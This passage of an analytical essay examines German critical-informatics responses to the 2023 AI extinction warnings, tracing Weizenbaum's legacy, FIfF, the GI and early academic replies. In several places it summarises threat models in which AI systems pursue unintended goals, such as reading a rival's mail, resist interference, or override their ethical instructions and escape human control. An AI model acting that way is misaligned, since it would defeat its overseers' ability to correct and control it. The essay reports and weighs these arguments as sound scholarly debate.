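# The Distraction-and-Hype Critique of AI Extinction Warnings in German Critical Informatics

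## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the argument made against them

In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers and company heads twice publicly warned that advanced AI might escape human control or wipe out humanity. Many computer scientists in Germany answered that such warnings are hype, that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, and that they suit the large American companies that build it. The harms they cite include surveillance, discrimination, exploited data work, military use, rising energy consumption and the concentration of power in a few firms. Their answer grew out of critical informatics (*kritische Informatik*), a strand of German-speaking computer science that studies computing as a matter of power and social responsibility. Its best-known figure is Joseph Weizenbaum, the German-American computer scientist who wrote the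 early chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and became a lifelong critic of faith in computers.

### The two statements

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

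Little of this letter is about extinction. The institute asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, whether they should take over all jobs, whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace them, and whether anyone should risk "loss of control of our civilization". Only the last two questions concern the end of human rule. Most of the policies on its list (new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks, audits, liability for damage, public money for safety research) would also help against fraud or discrimination. The list of research cited for the opening sentence starts with the "stochastic parrots" paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which German critics cite against the letter's picture of AI.

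By 5 May the Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures, and the total on its website later reached 31,810. Prominent signatories included Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio of Montreal; Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Hector Geffner of RWTH Aachen and Harald Baayen of Tübingen signed from German universities. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several organisations, and the other signatories first saw it when asked to sign. The institute also admitted that someone had maliciously added false names before it could check the list, and that some real signatories agreed with the letter only in part.

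Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence of 22 words states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It does not make a demand, set a date or explain how extinction would come about. The Center explained in the preamble that it kept the statement short because experts found it hard to voice their gravest worries, and a single sentence would let them see how many others shared them.

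More than 350 people signed at the outset. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both Turing Award winners, head the list. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executives of the leading laboratories, also signed. None of them appears among the March letter's prominent names. The Center for AI Safety also listed Frank Hutter, professor of machine learning at Freiburg. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

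### Why the signatories were worried

Signatories gave their reasoning in texts under their own names, and Bengio's account was the most explicit. His *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, written in the same month as the one-sentence statement, called a system autonomous and goal-directed if it sets its own goals and tries to reach them, possibly as steps towards a goal that people gave it. When people give a system a task and leave it to work out the means, it can set intermediate goals that nobody intended. A program given the task of winning a contract might, for instance, adopt the goal of reading a rival's mail.

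With a weak system, this is a nuisance that its operators can correct. The worry is about systems more capable than people, whose operators might neither notice in time nor be able to intervene. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* summarised Bengio's point by contrasting AI with toasters and calculators, which people use for their own ends. The Center wrote that choosing safe goals for a machine that works out for itself how to reach them is an unsolved technical and political problem.

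A month later, Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* split the worry into statements that a reader can accept or reject separately, each assuming that regulation does not change much. They include that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman system at a price a midsize company can afford, that somebody will then deliberately give such a system a catastrophic task, and that somebody will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and "dangerously misaligned", meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not want. Deliberate misuse requires only a capable machine and a malicious person, while the misalignment route requires a machine that pursues unintended goals. None of the steps requires the machine to be conscious or to feel anything, which matters a good deal for the German reply.

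### Three claims in the German reply

Critics in the United States had a compact answer ready. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the May sentence "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and argued that it distracts the public and regulators from concrete harms. Hype, self-interest and distraction all fit into one breath here, and German texts often join them in the same way. They are separate claims, though:

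- The hype claim: extinction warnings rest on exaggerated or mistaken ideas of what AI systems are and can do.
- The distraction claim: extinction warnings take attention, money or regulation away from present harms.
- The interest claim: extinction warnings benefit the large, mostly American, companies that build AI.

A warning can be false, profit whoever issues it, or distract people from other problems, and any of these can be true while the others are not. Suppose a maker of smoke alarms correctly warns a town that the wiring in its old houses is dangerous, and sells thousands of alarms as a result. A year later the firm warns of a wall paint that turns out to be harmless, but the warning distracts no one, because the town council reads the letter and spends its money as planned. Proof that OpenAI gained from the May 2023 statement would likewise not settle whether AI could cause extinction.

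**Hype.** The Berlin computer scientist Rainer Rehak made all three claims in his essay *Zwischen Macht und Mythos* ("Between Power and Myth") (Rehak, 2023). He concluded that humanity should expect neither salvation by a good AI nor extinction by an evil superintelligence. He considered all existing systems, including large language models, specialised tools. A language model computes the most likely next word from statistical relations in its training texts, without using the meaning of the words. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can do most intellectual tasks people can, did not exist, and he saw no solid sign that anyone could build it on current computer architectures.

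Rehak's objection defeats Bengio's argument only if systems more capable than people are impossible or too distant to need planning for, or if such systems would reliably stay within the purposes people set. Evidence on the first condition comes from what systems can do and how fast they improve, and evidence on the second comes from experiments that test whether trained systems pursue ends their makers did not intend. Both kinds of evidence go out of date quickly. Rehak was judging the systems of 2023, so his verdict may not apply to later ones.

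Rehak's definition of AGI includes motivation, consciousness and emotions. A proof that digital computers can never be conscious would rule out AGI in this sense, but it would not refute the steps in Bengio's argument unless pursuing a goal requires consciousness. Rehak comes close to saying that it does. He argued that real action presupposes intention, an inner picture of the situation and a conscious choice, and that AI systems only behave. But a chess program that plays for checkmate can beat its opponent whether or not we call what it does action. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, and the rest concerns behaviour, which researchers can test.

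The Future of Life Institute conceded that it might be wrong about AGI arriving soon, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right. Critics cannot rebut that position just by observing that nobody has shown AGI to be possible. They have to argue that the chance is small enough to disregard. The signatories also need to give some reason to think the chance is more than a bare possibility.

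Urs Gasser, a professor of public policy at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), criticized the letter as a distraction within two weeks of its date. In the TUM interview *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), he complained that the letter drew attention away from questions that deserved it more, such as the misinformation and bias that ChatGPT was already spreading and the tools already available for governing AI. Yet he accepted an important part of the warning, agreeing with the signatories that probably nobody knew how to train extremely powerful systems to be always reliable and harmless.

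For the distraction claim to hold, attention, money or lawmakers' time must be scarce enough that one concern gains at the other's expense. The warnings must have had that effect, and the resources they took must be ones that would otherwise have gone to present harms rather than to an unrelated topic. The amount of press coverage, research budgets and the history of bills before and after spring 2023 are all relevant evidence, although none of them directly shows what would have happened without the warnings. Philosophers have since analyzed the argument premise by premise.

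The distraction critique concerns the warnings' effects, so the signatories' good intentions do not settle whether it is right. The Future of Life Institute called discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, weapons and environmental damage deeply concerning, pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act, and denied that anyone had to choose between these problems and existential risk. The Center for AI Safety likewise wrote that society must deal with the harms people already feel. The accompanying text, which the German monthly Blätter documented as *Wenn die KI weiter fortgeschritten ist* (2023), mentions bias, autonomous weapons, misinformation and cyberattacks before existential risk. It is therefore unfair to accuse the organisers of ignoring present harms, though newspapers and ministers may still have remembered only the word "extinction".

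Rehak meant something different by distraction. He argued that when people describe AI systems as independent actors, they lose sight of the companies and public authorities that program, buy and use them for their own purposes. His complaint is about who gets the blame, so it could be right even if coverage of present harms had doubled since 2023. Testing it would require finding out whether people who hear AI described as an actor hold its makers less responsible.

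The most developed version of the argument that extinction warnings serve the AI industry's interests comes from outside computer science. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making. His *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) compares AI firms with the cigarette makers who, from 1953 on, answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, he argues, instead talk up future catastrophe so that present harms look small and only their companies seem able to control the technology. He notes that none of the executives who demanded a moratorium in March 2023 kept to it. He also notes that in September 2023 the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the one-sentence warning from May and moments later praised the voluntary rules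 of American companies.

This sequence of events fits several explanations. The interest claim has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that companies gained from the warnings, for example through softer laws or more investment, whatever their motives. Legislative records and lobbying disclosures can support that. The stronger version is that executives issued the warnings in order to gain. Supporting it would require internal documents, or conduct that makes no sense if they believed what they signed. As an example of such conduct, Rehak cited a newspaper report of April 2023 that Musk was founding an AI company despite having signed the call for a pause. Kayser-Bril himself thought a secret agreement unlikely and supposed that executives had simply recognised a story that worked.

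The signature lists give the interest claim mixed support. The chief executives of the leading laboratories signed the one-sentence May statement, which required nothing of them, but not the earlier letter, which would have stopped their work for six months. This fits the interest claim, but it also fits managers who are worried but afraid of falling behind, which is roughly how the Future of Life Institute explained the laboratories' behaviour. Meta's absence from the May list is evidence against an industry-wide strategy. Kayser-Bril also wrongly describes the May text as published by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. A non-profit published it, and university scientists made up much of the list.

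### Three German organisations

Much of the German reply comes from people connected with one of three bodies, which differ in what they are for.

FIfF, the Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility), is an activist association that campaigns against surveillance and the military use of computing. Computer scientists from the peace movement, including Weizenbaum, founded it in 1984, and it had about 700 members in 2021 (FIfF, 2021). It publishes the quarterly *FIfF-Kommunikation*.

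The Weizenbaum Institute is a Berlin research institute founded in 2017. It is named after Weizenbaum, who died in 2008, and describes his critical study of computers and society as fundamental to its work. The federal research ministry and the state of Berlin fund it, and universities in Berlin and Potsdam and two other research institutes support it. Its social scientists, lawyers and computer scientists study digitalisation and advise politicians, businesses and civil society.

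The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), founded in 1969, is the professional society for informatics. Its *About us* page lists more than 17,000 individual and 250 corporate members, which makes it the largest society of its kind in the German-speaking world. People join FIfF because they share its political aims, so it can take sides easily, whereas the GI has to speak for companies as well as university researchers and civil servants.

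The organizations' memberships overlap, and one person's text does not automatically represent an organization's position. Rehak was deputy chair of FIfF in 2021. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2026), the English version of his argument, lists his affiliations as the Weizenbaum Institute and the Berlin Social Science Center. He wrote both versions under his own name.

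## Weizenbaum and the founding of FIfF, 1966 to 2008

Weizenbaum died fifteen years before the two statements on AI risk, so the German critics who invoke him are applying what he wrote about much older machines. He came from a Jewish family in Berlin that fled to the United States in 1936. Before he joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963, he had programmed computers at a US Navy missile base and helped General Electric build the first computer system for a bank. He criticised computing after building a good deal of it himself, often with military money. The US Department of Defense paid for part of the work on the program that made him famous.

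### How ELIZA worked

ELIZA carried on a conversation by rearranging the words its user typed. Weizenbaum's paper *ELIZA* (1966) describes the procedure in enough detail for a reader to carry it out by hand. If the user types "It seems that you hate me", the program looks up each word from left to right in a dictionary of keywords and finds "you". It then tries the templates listed under that keyword until one fits. One template matches any number of words, then "you", then any number of words, then "me", so it divides the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule joins the stock phrase "What makes you think I", the third piece and "you", and ELIZA prints "What makes you think I hate you".

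The program can do this without knowing what hating is. Weizenbaum compared it to a foreigner with a good ear but little English who hears "I am very unhappy these days," understands only "I am," and politely asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

A few refinements made the result livelier. Some keywords outrank others, and the program drops one if a higher-ranking one turns up later in the sentence. It splits the input at commas and full stops, works on one phrase and discards the rest. If it finds no keyword, it prints a remark without content or, under certain conditions, returns to something the user typed earlier. In the paper's sample conversation, a young woman says at the start that her boyfriend made her come there. Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend.

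Weizenbaum kept the keywords and rules in a separate file, the script, so that anyone could give the program a new role without rewriting it. Scripts existed in English, German and Welsh. The famous one imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients mainly by reflecting their own statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can appear to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker attributes knowledge and insight to the listener, whether or not the listener has them.

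Weizenbaum published ELIZA's workings so that readers would move it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Programs dazzle people, he wrote, until someone explains in plain language how they work, and then the observer thinks "I could have written that".

### What the reactions taught him

Many people went on talking to ELIZA as if it were a person. Some wanted to be alone with it, the reaction named in the title of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, Weizenbaum was also shocked that therapists suggested automating therapy with such programs, and that people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of making computers understand ordinary language. The tendency to credit a program with understanding because it produces human-like language is now called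 the ELIZA effect. It need not involve a false belief. The Weizenbaum Institute's brochure *Künstliche Intelligenz zwischen Mythos und Kritik* ("Artificial Intelligence between Myth and Criticism") supposes that hardly anyone seriously took ELIZA for an intelligent being, and that some users simply felt understood.

Weizenbaum did not turn against his field at once. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, argued that how much understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose, and that absolute understanding is impossible for people and machines alike. This engineer's view put people and programs on the same scale, but by the 1970s he rejected any such comparison. The therapists' proposal had angered him more than the users' credulity, because he thought it showed a lack of respect for people who needed help. He feared that people who treat computers as human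 will come to measure humans against computers. Ben-Aaron (1985), introducing an interview for MIT's student newspaper, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, wrote that the reaction to ELIZA had moved Weizenbaum to write his best-known book.

The ELIZA effect is good evidence that fluent conversation proves little about the program producing it, but it does not bear on abilities that people can test in other ways, such as winning at chess or writing software that runs. Weizenbaum's debunking worked because he had written every rule himself and could show it to his readers. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who worked on AI programs for chemistry at Stanford, noticed the limits of this method early. In his New York Times review of Weizenbaum's book, Lederberg (1976) expected the harder problems to need programs that grow out of a starting program, without a human author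 writing them in detail. He wrote that each of these programs would be another "experiment, to be validated only by experience". Today's language models, which companies train on huge amounts of text, are much closer to Lederberg's description than to ELIZA.

### *Computer Power and Human Reason*

Weizenbaum's book appeared in 1976, and in German a year later as *Die Macht der Computer und die Ohnmacht der Vernunft*. It is mainly about which tasks people should give to computers. He based his argument on instrumental reason, an idea he took from the philosopher Max Horkheimer. A person who reasons instrumentally looks for the best means to a given end without asking whether the end is good or the means are decent. Weizenbaum thought the successes of science and engineering had spread this habit to the rest of life, a process he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason".

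The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* retells one of Weizenbaum's examples, from the Vietnam War. A group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but did not think a moral objection would be enough. They accepted the military's goal and proposed the widespread use of landmines as another way to achieve it.

The book's subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, refers to a related distinction between deciding and choosing. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computation that can in principle be programmed, whereas choosing draws on judgment, which includes emotions and other things that cannot be reduced to numbers. Although computers could decide in this sense, Weizenbaum did not want them to make important decisions, because they would always lack compassion and wisdom.

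According to the Weizenbaum Institute, Weizenbaum drew two limits on the use of computers. The first concerns effectiveness. Social problems and conflicts between people have no technical solution, so using a computer to solve them will hide the cause and may make matters worse. A computer does not help a child who cannot learn because of bullying, trouble at home or an overworked teacher. The second limit is moral. He wrote that people should not give certain tasks to computers, whether or not computers can do them. His standard example was psychotherapy, because a computer has no body or life story and so lacks the experience from which one person understands another.

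Weizenbaum's moral limit would hold even if AI systems could do what their makers promise, whereas the German reply of 2023 relies heavily on the point that they cannot. The limit applies to a perfect artificial therapist as much as to ELIZA, and it becomes more urgent as the machines improve. The St Andrews lecturer notes that Weizenbaum did not attack the possibility of AI, only its use in some situations.

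Lederberg read Weizenbaum differently, as prophesying that machines would never emulate the human creative imagination to any significant degree, and backing this mainly with repeated assertions of personal faith. The two readings are compatible if Weizenbaum allowed that machines might become very capable but denied that they would become human. Still, Lederberg fairly complained that the book wavered between disparaging what AI could do, dismay at people's faith in it and fear of what would follow if it worked. He found one argument persuasive, that human understanding rests on a lifetime of having been human and having shared love. But Lederberg was hardly a neutral judge. He worked in the field under attack, and he sent his text to John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and was collecting comments on the book.

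Weizenbaum warned that machines able to interpret speech would make large-scale wire-tapping irresistible. According to Lederberg, he also denied in the same book that anyone could build them. Lederberg answered that such machines might also spare millions of office workers the drudgery of transcription. Half a century later, phones routinely recognise speech, so Weizenbaum was wrong about feasibility. That mistake does not undermine his worry about surveillance, which depended on what the state would do with a working machine.

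### The "artificial intelligentsia" and Minsky's forecast

Weizenbaum nicknamed some of his colleagues the "artificial intelligentsia". They included Marvin Minsky of MIT, McCarthy, the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize. He respected their science but mocked what they told the public. In a 1957 talk, for example, Simon announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A computer did not beat the champion until 1997.

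Lederberg conceded that such prophecies had been wrong, but thought it unfair to attack colleagues with quotations from twenty years earlier, since wiser people had already learned their lesson. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher for the American foundation Open Philanthropy, later checked the original texts and largely agreed with him. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), he dated the peak of exaggeration to 1956 to 1973, before Weizenbaum's book came out. Opinion was divided even then. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, while 42 per cent thought they would take more than fifty. Weizenbaum's mockery therefore applied more to a few famous men than to the field as a whole.

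The boldest forecast that writers attribute to this circle is Minsky's. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot in California, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and some months later have powers beyond calculation. Much later in the article, discussing computers in charge of a nation's economy or nuclear defence, Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets".

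The Weizenbaum Institute's brochure combines the two passages, making a conditional warning part of a forecast with a deadline. In its version, Minsky predicted that a superintelligence would exist in less than ten years, that computers would then take control, and that people could be glad to end up as pets.

The brochure also omits that Minsky disputed the quotation. Muehlhauser found in histories of AI that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when the article appeared, and that in an interview published in 1997 he called the three-to-eight-year forecast "made up". Minsky remembered agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Darrach was certainly an unreliable reporter. He misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the machine rolling from office to office, although Bert Raphael, one of its builders,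 said that his team never demonstrated anything to Darrach. But Minsky may have remembered his own forecasts too generously, because Muehlhauser found no trace of him endorsing the four-to-four-hundred formula before 1981. In 1967 Minsky had written in print, under his own name, that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That sentence is a better example of failed prophecy for critics to use than the one from Life.

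The Life article's wording should be treated with caution, but the article is also an early warning about loss of control. Minsky and his colleagues at Project MAC, the MIT programme where Weizenbaum had built ELIZA, told Darrach that a computer able to program itself might override the ethical instructions people had given it, even without malice. Switching off a system that defended a country, they said, would be like cutting off the country's food supply. Minsky said he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon. Weizenbaum worked a few doors away from people whose argument was close to the one Bengio would make in 2023.

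Weizenbaum's known quarrel with Minsky was instead about the picture of human beings that went with the forecasts. Minsky told Darrach that the brain is just a computer made out of meat. Weizenbaum considered such comparisons dangerous. He recalled that the Nazis had portrayed Jews as vermin, and said this metaphor had legitimised mass murder. Metaphors that turn people into machines, he thought, destroy reverence for human beings and make their possible end seem bearable. In the Life article, the computer-memory expert Ross Quillian was asked which side he would take in a conflict between people and machines. He replied that his loyalty went to intelligent life, whatever the medium. This was the kind of attitude Weizenbaum feared. He did think about the end of humanity, and he saw the danger in people who no longer minded it. Lederberg objected that the worst tyrannies, including Nazism,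 had never doubted that life has a unique vital force, but had merely claimed more than an equal share of it for their own people. This is a serious objection to Weizenbaum's history, but it does not show that contempt for human beings is harmless in an engineer.

### FIfF and the threat of nuclear war

In the early 1980s, the possible end of humanity was an everyday political issue in West Germany. NATO began stationing new American medium-range nuclear missiles there in late 1983, despite enormous protests. Computers were part of what frightened people. American early-warning systems had falsely reported Soviet attacks in November 1979, because of a training program, and in June 1980, because of a faulty chip. Officers recognised the errors in time. Computer scientists in the peace movement warned that a later error might start a war, especially because missiles stationed close to their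 targets left very little time to check an alarm.

Weizenbaum had helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in the United States in 1981, three years before FIfF was established. According to FIfF's *Informatiker:innen für Frieden*, a memorandum for its fortieth anniversary, the "unholy" connection between computing and armaments has been a central theme for the association from the start. Weizenbaum considered computing a dual-use technology and held that its makers must assume the military will use whatever they build for civilians.

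Weizenbaum addressed computer scientists directly in his 1986 talk "Not without us", part of which Zona-M's *Dear "Computer Professionals", this is for YOU* (2022) reproduces with light editing. He complained that they speak readily of systems that understand, see, decide and judge, without noticing their own "immeasurable naivete" about these ideas. Such language, he said, turns the real problems they work on into harmless fairy tales. He thus connected his earlier objection to the word "understand" with the question of armaments. He considered exaggerated talk about machines a moral fault because it helps the people who build weapons avoid seeing what they do.

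The German profession honoured Weizenbaum for this sort of criticism. The GI's section on informatics and society gave him an honorary prize in 1992. He moved back to Berlin in 1996, and in 2003 the GI as a whole made him an honorary member, so German computer scientists who cite him against American technology companies are citing someone their main professional society has honoured.

### An earlier warning of annihilation

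FIfF thus grew out of a warning that a technology might destroy humanity and that computers might set off the disaster by accident. People from the same tradition later dismissed a similar warning about AI. They have obvious grounds for treating the cases differently, since the weapons of 1984 existed and one could say who was responsible for them.

The first ground is strong. The United States had used nuclear weapons on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so their effects were known. The missiles stood in known places, and the warning computers were known to have failed. In 2023, no AI system more capable than people existed, and the extinction warnings depended on one. Yet the peace movement was also warning of something that had never happened, a war started by a computer. It reasoned from false alarms to a catastrophe without precedent and demanded action before it came, so its members cannot object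 to the AI warnings merely because such a disaster has never occurred. The cases differ in how much of the chain of causes was already in place. This difference in evidence between 1984 and 2023 was very large, but it shrinks if researchers find further links in working systems.

Warnings of war by computer error and of AI extinction differ less over responsibility than they seem to. Nobody orders a war that starts by computer error, but the governments that rely on an unreliable system and the engineers who build it are answerable for it, and the peace movement named both. One can also name those responsible for AI, as the March 2023 letter did when it called on the laboratories to stop training larger models. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 named nobody, and a critic in Weizenbaum's tradition can fairly object to that. But this objection concerns how the signatories framed the warning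 and leaves open whether the danger is real.

FIfF's own memorandum points to common ground with the extinction warnings. In it, FIfF rejects weapons for which nobody can clearly assign responsibility, and demands that the military use no "potentially uncontrollable" technology. Anyone who applies that principle to weapons needs a reason not to apply it to a powerful civilian system. The only possible reasons are that the system is controllable or that it is too weak for control to matter.

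Weizenbaum asked his colleagues to refuse to build dangerous technology, whereas the chief executives who signed the extinction warning in May 2023 kept building the technology they had warned about. Their conduct is hard to defend by his standard, but it does not show that the warning was false.

### Which of the later claims did Weizenbaum make?

Weizenbaum made an early version of the hype claim. He ridiculed forecasts of machine intelligence, and his own program, ELIZA, showed how easily people come to believe that a machine understands them. He mostly criticized promises about AI rather than warnings. The Weizenbaum Institute supposes that he would have called Altman and Hinton the "new artificial intelligentsia". This is a guess, since he died in 2008 and knew neither ChatGPT nor the arguments that led Hinton to leave Google. None of his known writings answer Bengio's argument about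 unintended goals, which does not depend on a machine having human experience.

Weizenbaum did not argue that warnings of catastrophe take attention or money from other harms, and as a founder of FIfF he spent years giving such a warning himself. The closest point in his work is that technical solutions hide social causes. When a school buys computers for children whose problems have other causes, for example, the promise of help is the distraction.

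In a 1985 interview, Weizenbaum came closer to the claim that companies profit from warnings about AI. Asked whether computers would change society or strengthen old structures of power, he called the computer a fundamentally conservative force, according to the Weizenbaum Institute. His example was banking, which he knew first-hand. He argued that banks would have had to decentralise as the population grew, but the computer let them avoid the change. In this example, established institutions benefit from the computer itself. The claim that companies profit from warnings also assumes that fear of a powerful AI strengthens the firms that own it. Weizenbaum's remark makes a reader receptive to that assumption but gives no evidence for it.

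## First reactions from the GI and German academics, March to November 2023

No GI statement on the March letter or the May sentence has come to light, from 2023 or the three years since, although the GI is the main society of its profession and had honoured Weizenbaum. Individual professors, a Viennese initiative and witnesses before the Bundestag, the German parliament, did react, and their views differed a good deal.

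### What the GI published

Members of one GI group met in Frankfurt on 1 August 2023 to discuss ChatGPT as an aid for project managers. In the Gesellschaft für Informatik's *ChatGPT im Projektmanagement* (2023), the organisers introduced ChatGPT as a popular new tool, citing an estimate of 616 million monthly visitors and a forecast of a billion dollars in revenue by the end of 2024.

The society as a whole did issue formal statements in those months. On 24 August the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2023) commented on a draft law to protect critical infrastructure, which the interior ministry had sent out four weeks earlier. The GI may have been silent on the extinction warnings simply because nobody asked it to comment on them in the same way.

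The society's other outlets add little. Ursula Sury's article on regulating AI, *Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)*, appeared in the GI's magazine, *Informatik Spektrum*, in 2022, before either warning. A reply would most naturally come from the section on informatics and society. Its spokeswoman Christina Claß, a computer scientist in Jena, sent members a GI statement in February 2024, but it was about democracy and openness to the world.

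The AI section of the German Informatics Society (GI) published a statement on AI regulation on 1 August 2024, the day the EU's AI Act entered into force. According to *AI Section (FBKI) publishes statement on generative AI and the AI Act*, the section wants lawmakers to start from what it calls the social mechanism, the interaction between people and the programs that act for them. It argues that regulators should examine the setting because the same program can be harmless in one and damaging in another. Ralf Möller, who chaired the section, said that limiting the technology's performance or basing rules on a system's architecture "seems neither expedient nor possible across the board".

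Möller's principle would rule out the pause proposed in March 2023, which would have covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The AI Act also departs from the principle. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes such a risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, however people later use the model. In March 2025 Stefanie Schulz-Große (2025) explained these duties to the GI's regional group in Cologne in a talk, *Verwendung von KI-Modellen mit allgemeinem Verwendungszweck*, but she did not set out a GI position.

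The AI section rejected a performance limit but took no view on the danger. It did not call the warnings hype or a distraction, or accuse anyone of profiting from them. It asked for regulation that begins with the setting a system is intended for. This proposal is weakest in the case Bengio worried about, a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Such a system might do harm in a setting nobody chose for it, and the regulation would come too late. The section's emphasis on interaction leaves room for an answer, since it also wants researchers to prove properties of the programs themselves.

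### The first replies on the web

German computer scientists reacted before the GI did. On the morning of 30 March 2023, Rehm (2023) of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) answered a message about the open letter on mailing lists of the World Wide Web Consortium. "This letter is nothing but hype," he wrote, and he recommended an essay in which the American linguist Emily Bender urged policymakers not to fall for the distractions of "AI hype". Rehm made the hype claim himself and passed on the distraction claim, but he gave no argument for either beyond the link.

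On the same day, the Mail & Guardian's *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023) reported the same charge from Timnit Gebru's circle in the United States. The German reply therefore came partly from American criticism. Rehm, Gasser, Simon and the Viennese authors discussed below did not mention Weizenbaum, so the tradition of critical informatics was at most a background to these early texts.

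Stefan Decker, a professor at RWTH Aachen, reached a very different conclusion in *Re* (2023), his reply in the same discussion. He granted that machines might not take over, but he expected "carnage and suffering" because the new systems would upset every part of society and the economy without giving people the time to adapt that they had with the web. He also complained that Microsoft had known what GPT-4 could do since September 2022 and "did not care one bit". His reply shows that someone can doubt a machine takeover without thinking that the talk about AI is exaggerated.

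Later in the year, the publisher Barbara Budrich and Jannik Esser, a master's student in computer science, gave an argument for the hype claim in GWP, a journal for teachers of politics and economics. They wrote that people project human traits such as a hunger for power onto computing capacity, and they described neural networks as nothing more than multidimensional vectors that a computer multiplies together. That description is accurate, but one can't infer the limits of a neural network from it, any more than the limits of a brain from the fact that it consists of cells. Their point about projection is better, and it counts against anyone who imagines an AI that craves power. But it doesn't apply to Bengio's argument, which requires only a system that acquires resources or resists interference because this helps with some other task.

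### Gasser's three distractions

Urs Gasser of TUM was the first of these academics to spell out the distraction claim. In his TUM interview on 3 April, he argued that the letter's talk of AGI crowded out careful discussion of products then reaching the market. He also argued that the letter drew attention away from ChatGPT's misinformation and bias, and from the instruments already available for governing AI.

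He thought what mattered was whether anyone applied the instruments that already existed, and he named three. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had more than 400 tools for putting its AI principles into practice. The US standards agency NIST had published a 70-page guide to finding and managing bias. The third was "Constitutional AI", a method in which an AI system learns written principles of conduct from people and can then monitor another system's output.

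He opposed the pause on practical grounds, arguing that nobody could enforce it worldwide and that six months would be too short to put the proposed rules in place. He preferred to develop the technology in steps, adjust the safeguards along the way, and ban outright any uses that society does not want, such as autonomous weapons. He doubted that anyone could wait for proof of good effects before continuing development, because the effects of a technology are hard to predict and often unintended.

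Gasser described how attention ought to be divided and assumed that the letter had divided it badly. He gave no evidence that newspapers or lawmakers neglected bias because of the letter, and one of his own examples is evidence against his assumption. A few days after the letter became public, and before he spoke, the Italian data-protection authority provisionally banned ChatGPT and opened an investigation. This was a single decision, presumably prepared before the letter, but it suggests that the regulator had not lost sight of present harms.

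Gasser and the Future of Life Institute both wanted independent audits and binding law, and he wished that the letter's prominent signatories would press the US Congress to legislate. He disagreed with the letter about the pause and about AGI. He did not say that AGI was impossible, so he made the hype claim at most by implication, and he did not suggest that companies profited from the letter.

Helga Nowotny, an Austrian sociologist of science, later made a similar but more general point. She reported that most sceptics call for caution now to avert irreparable harm, and do not want to stir up fear of an event when nobody knows whether or when it will happen. This is a reason to give present harms a high priority, but a poor reason to ignore the uncertain event. FIfF's founders worked to prevent a nuclear war caused by a computer error, although nobody could have said when one would happen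 either.

### The Viennese statement on ChatGPT

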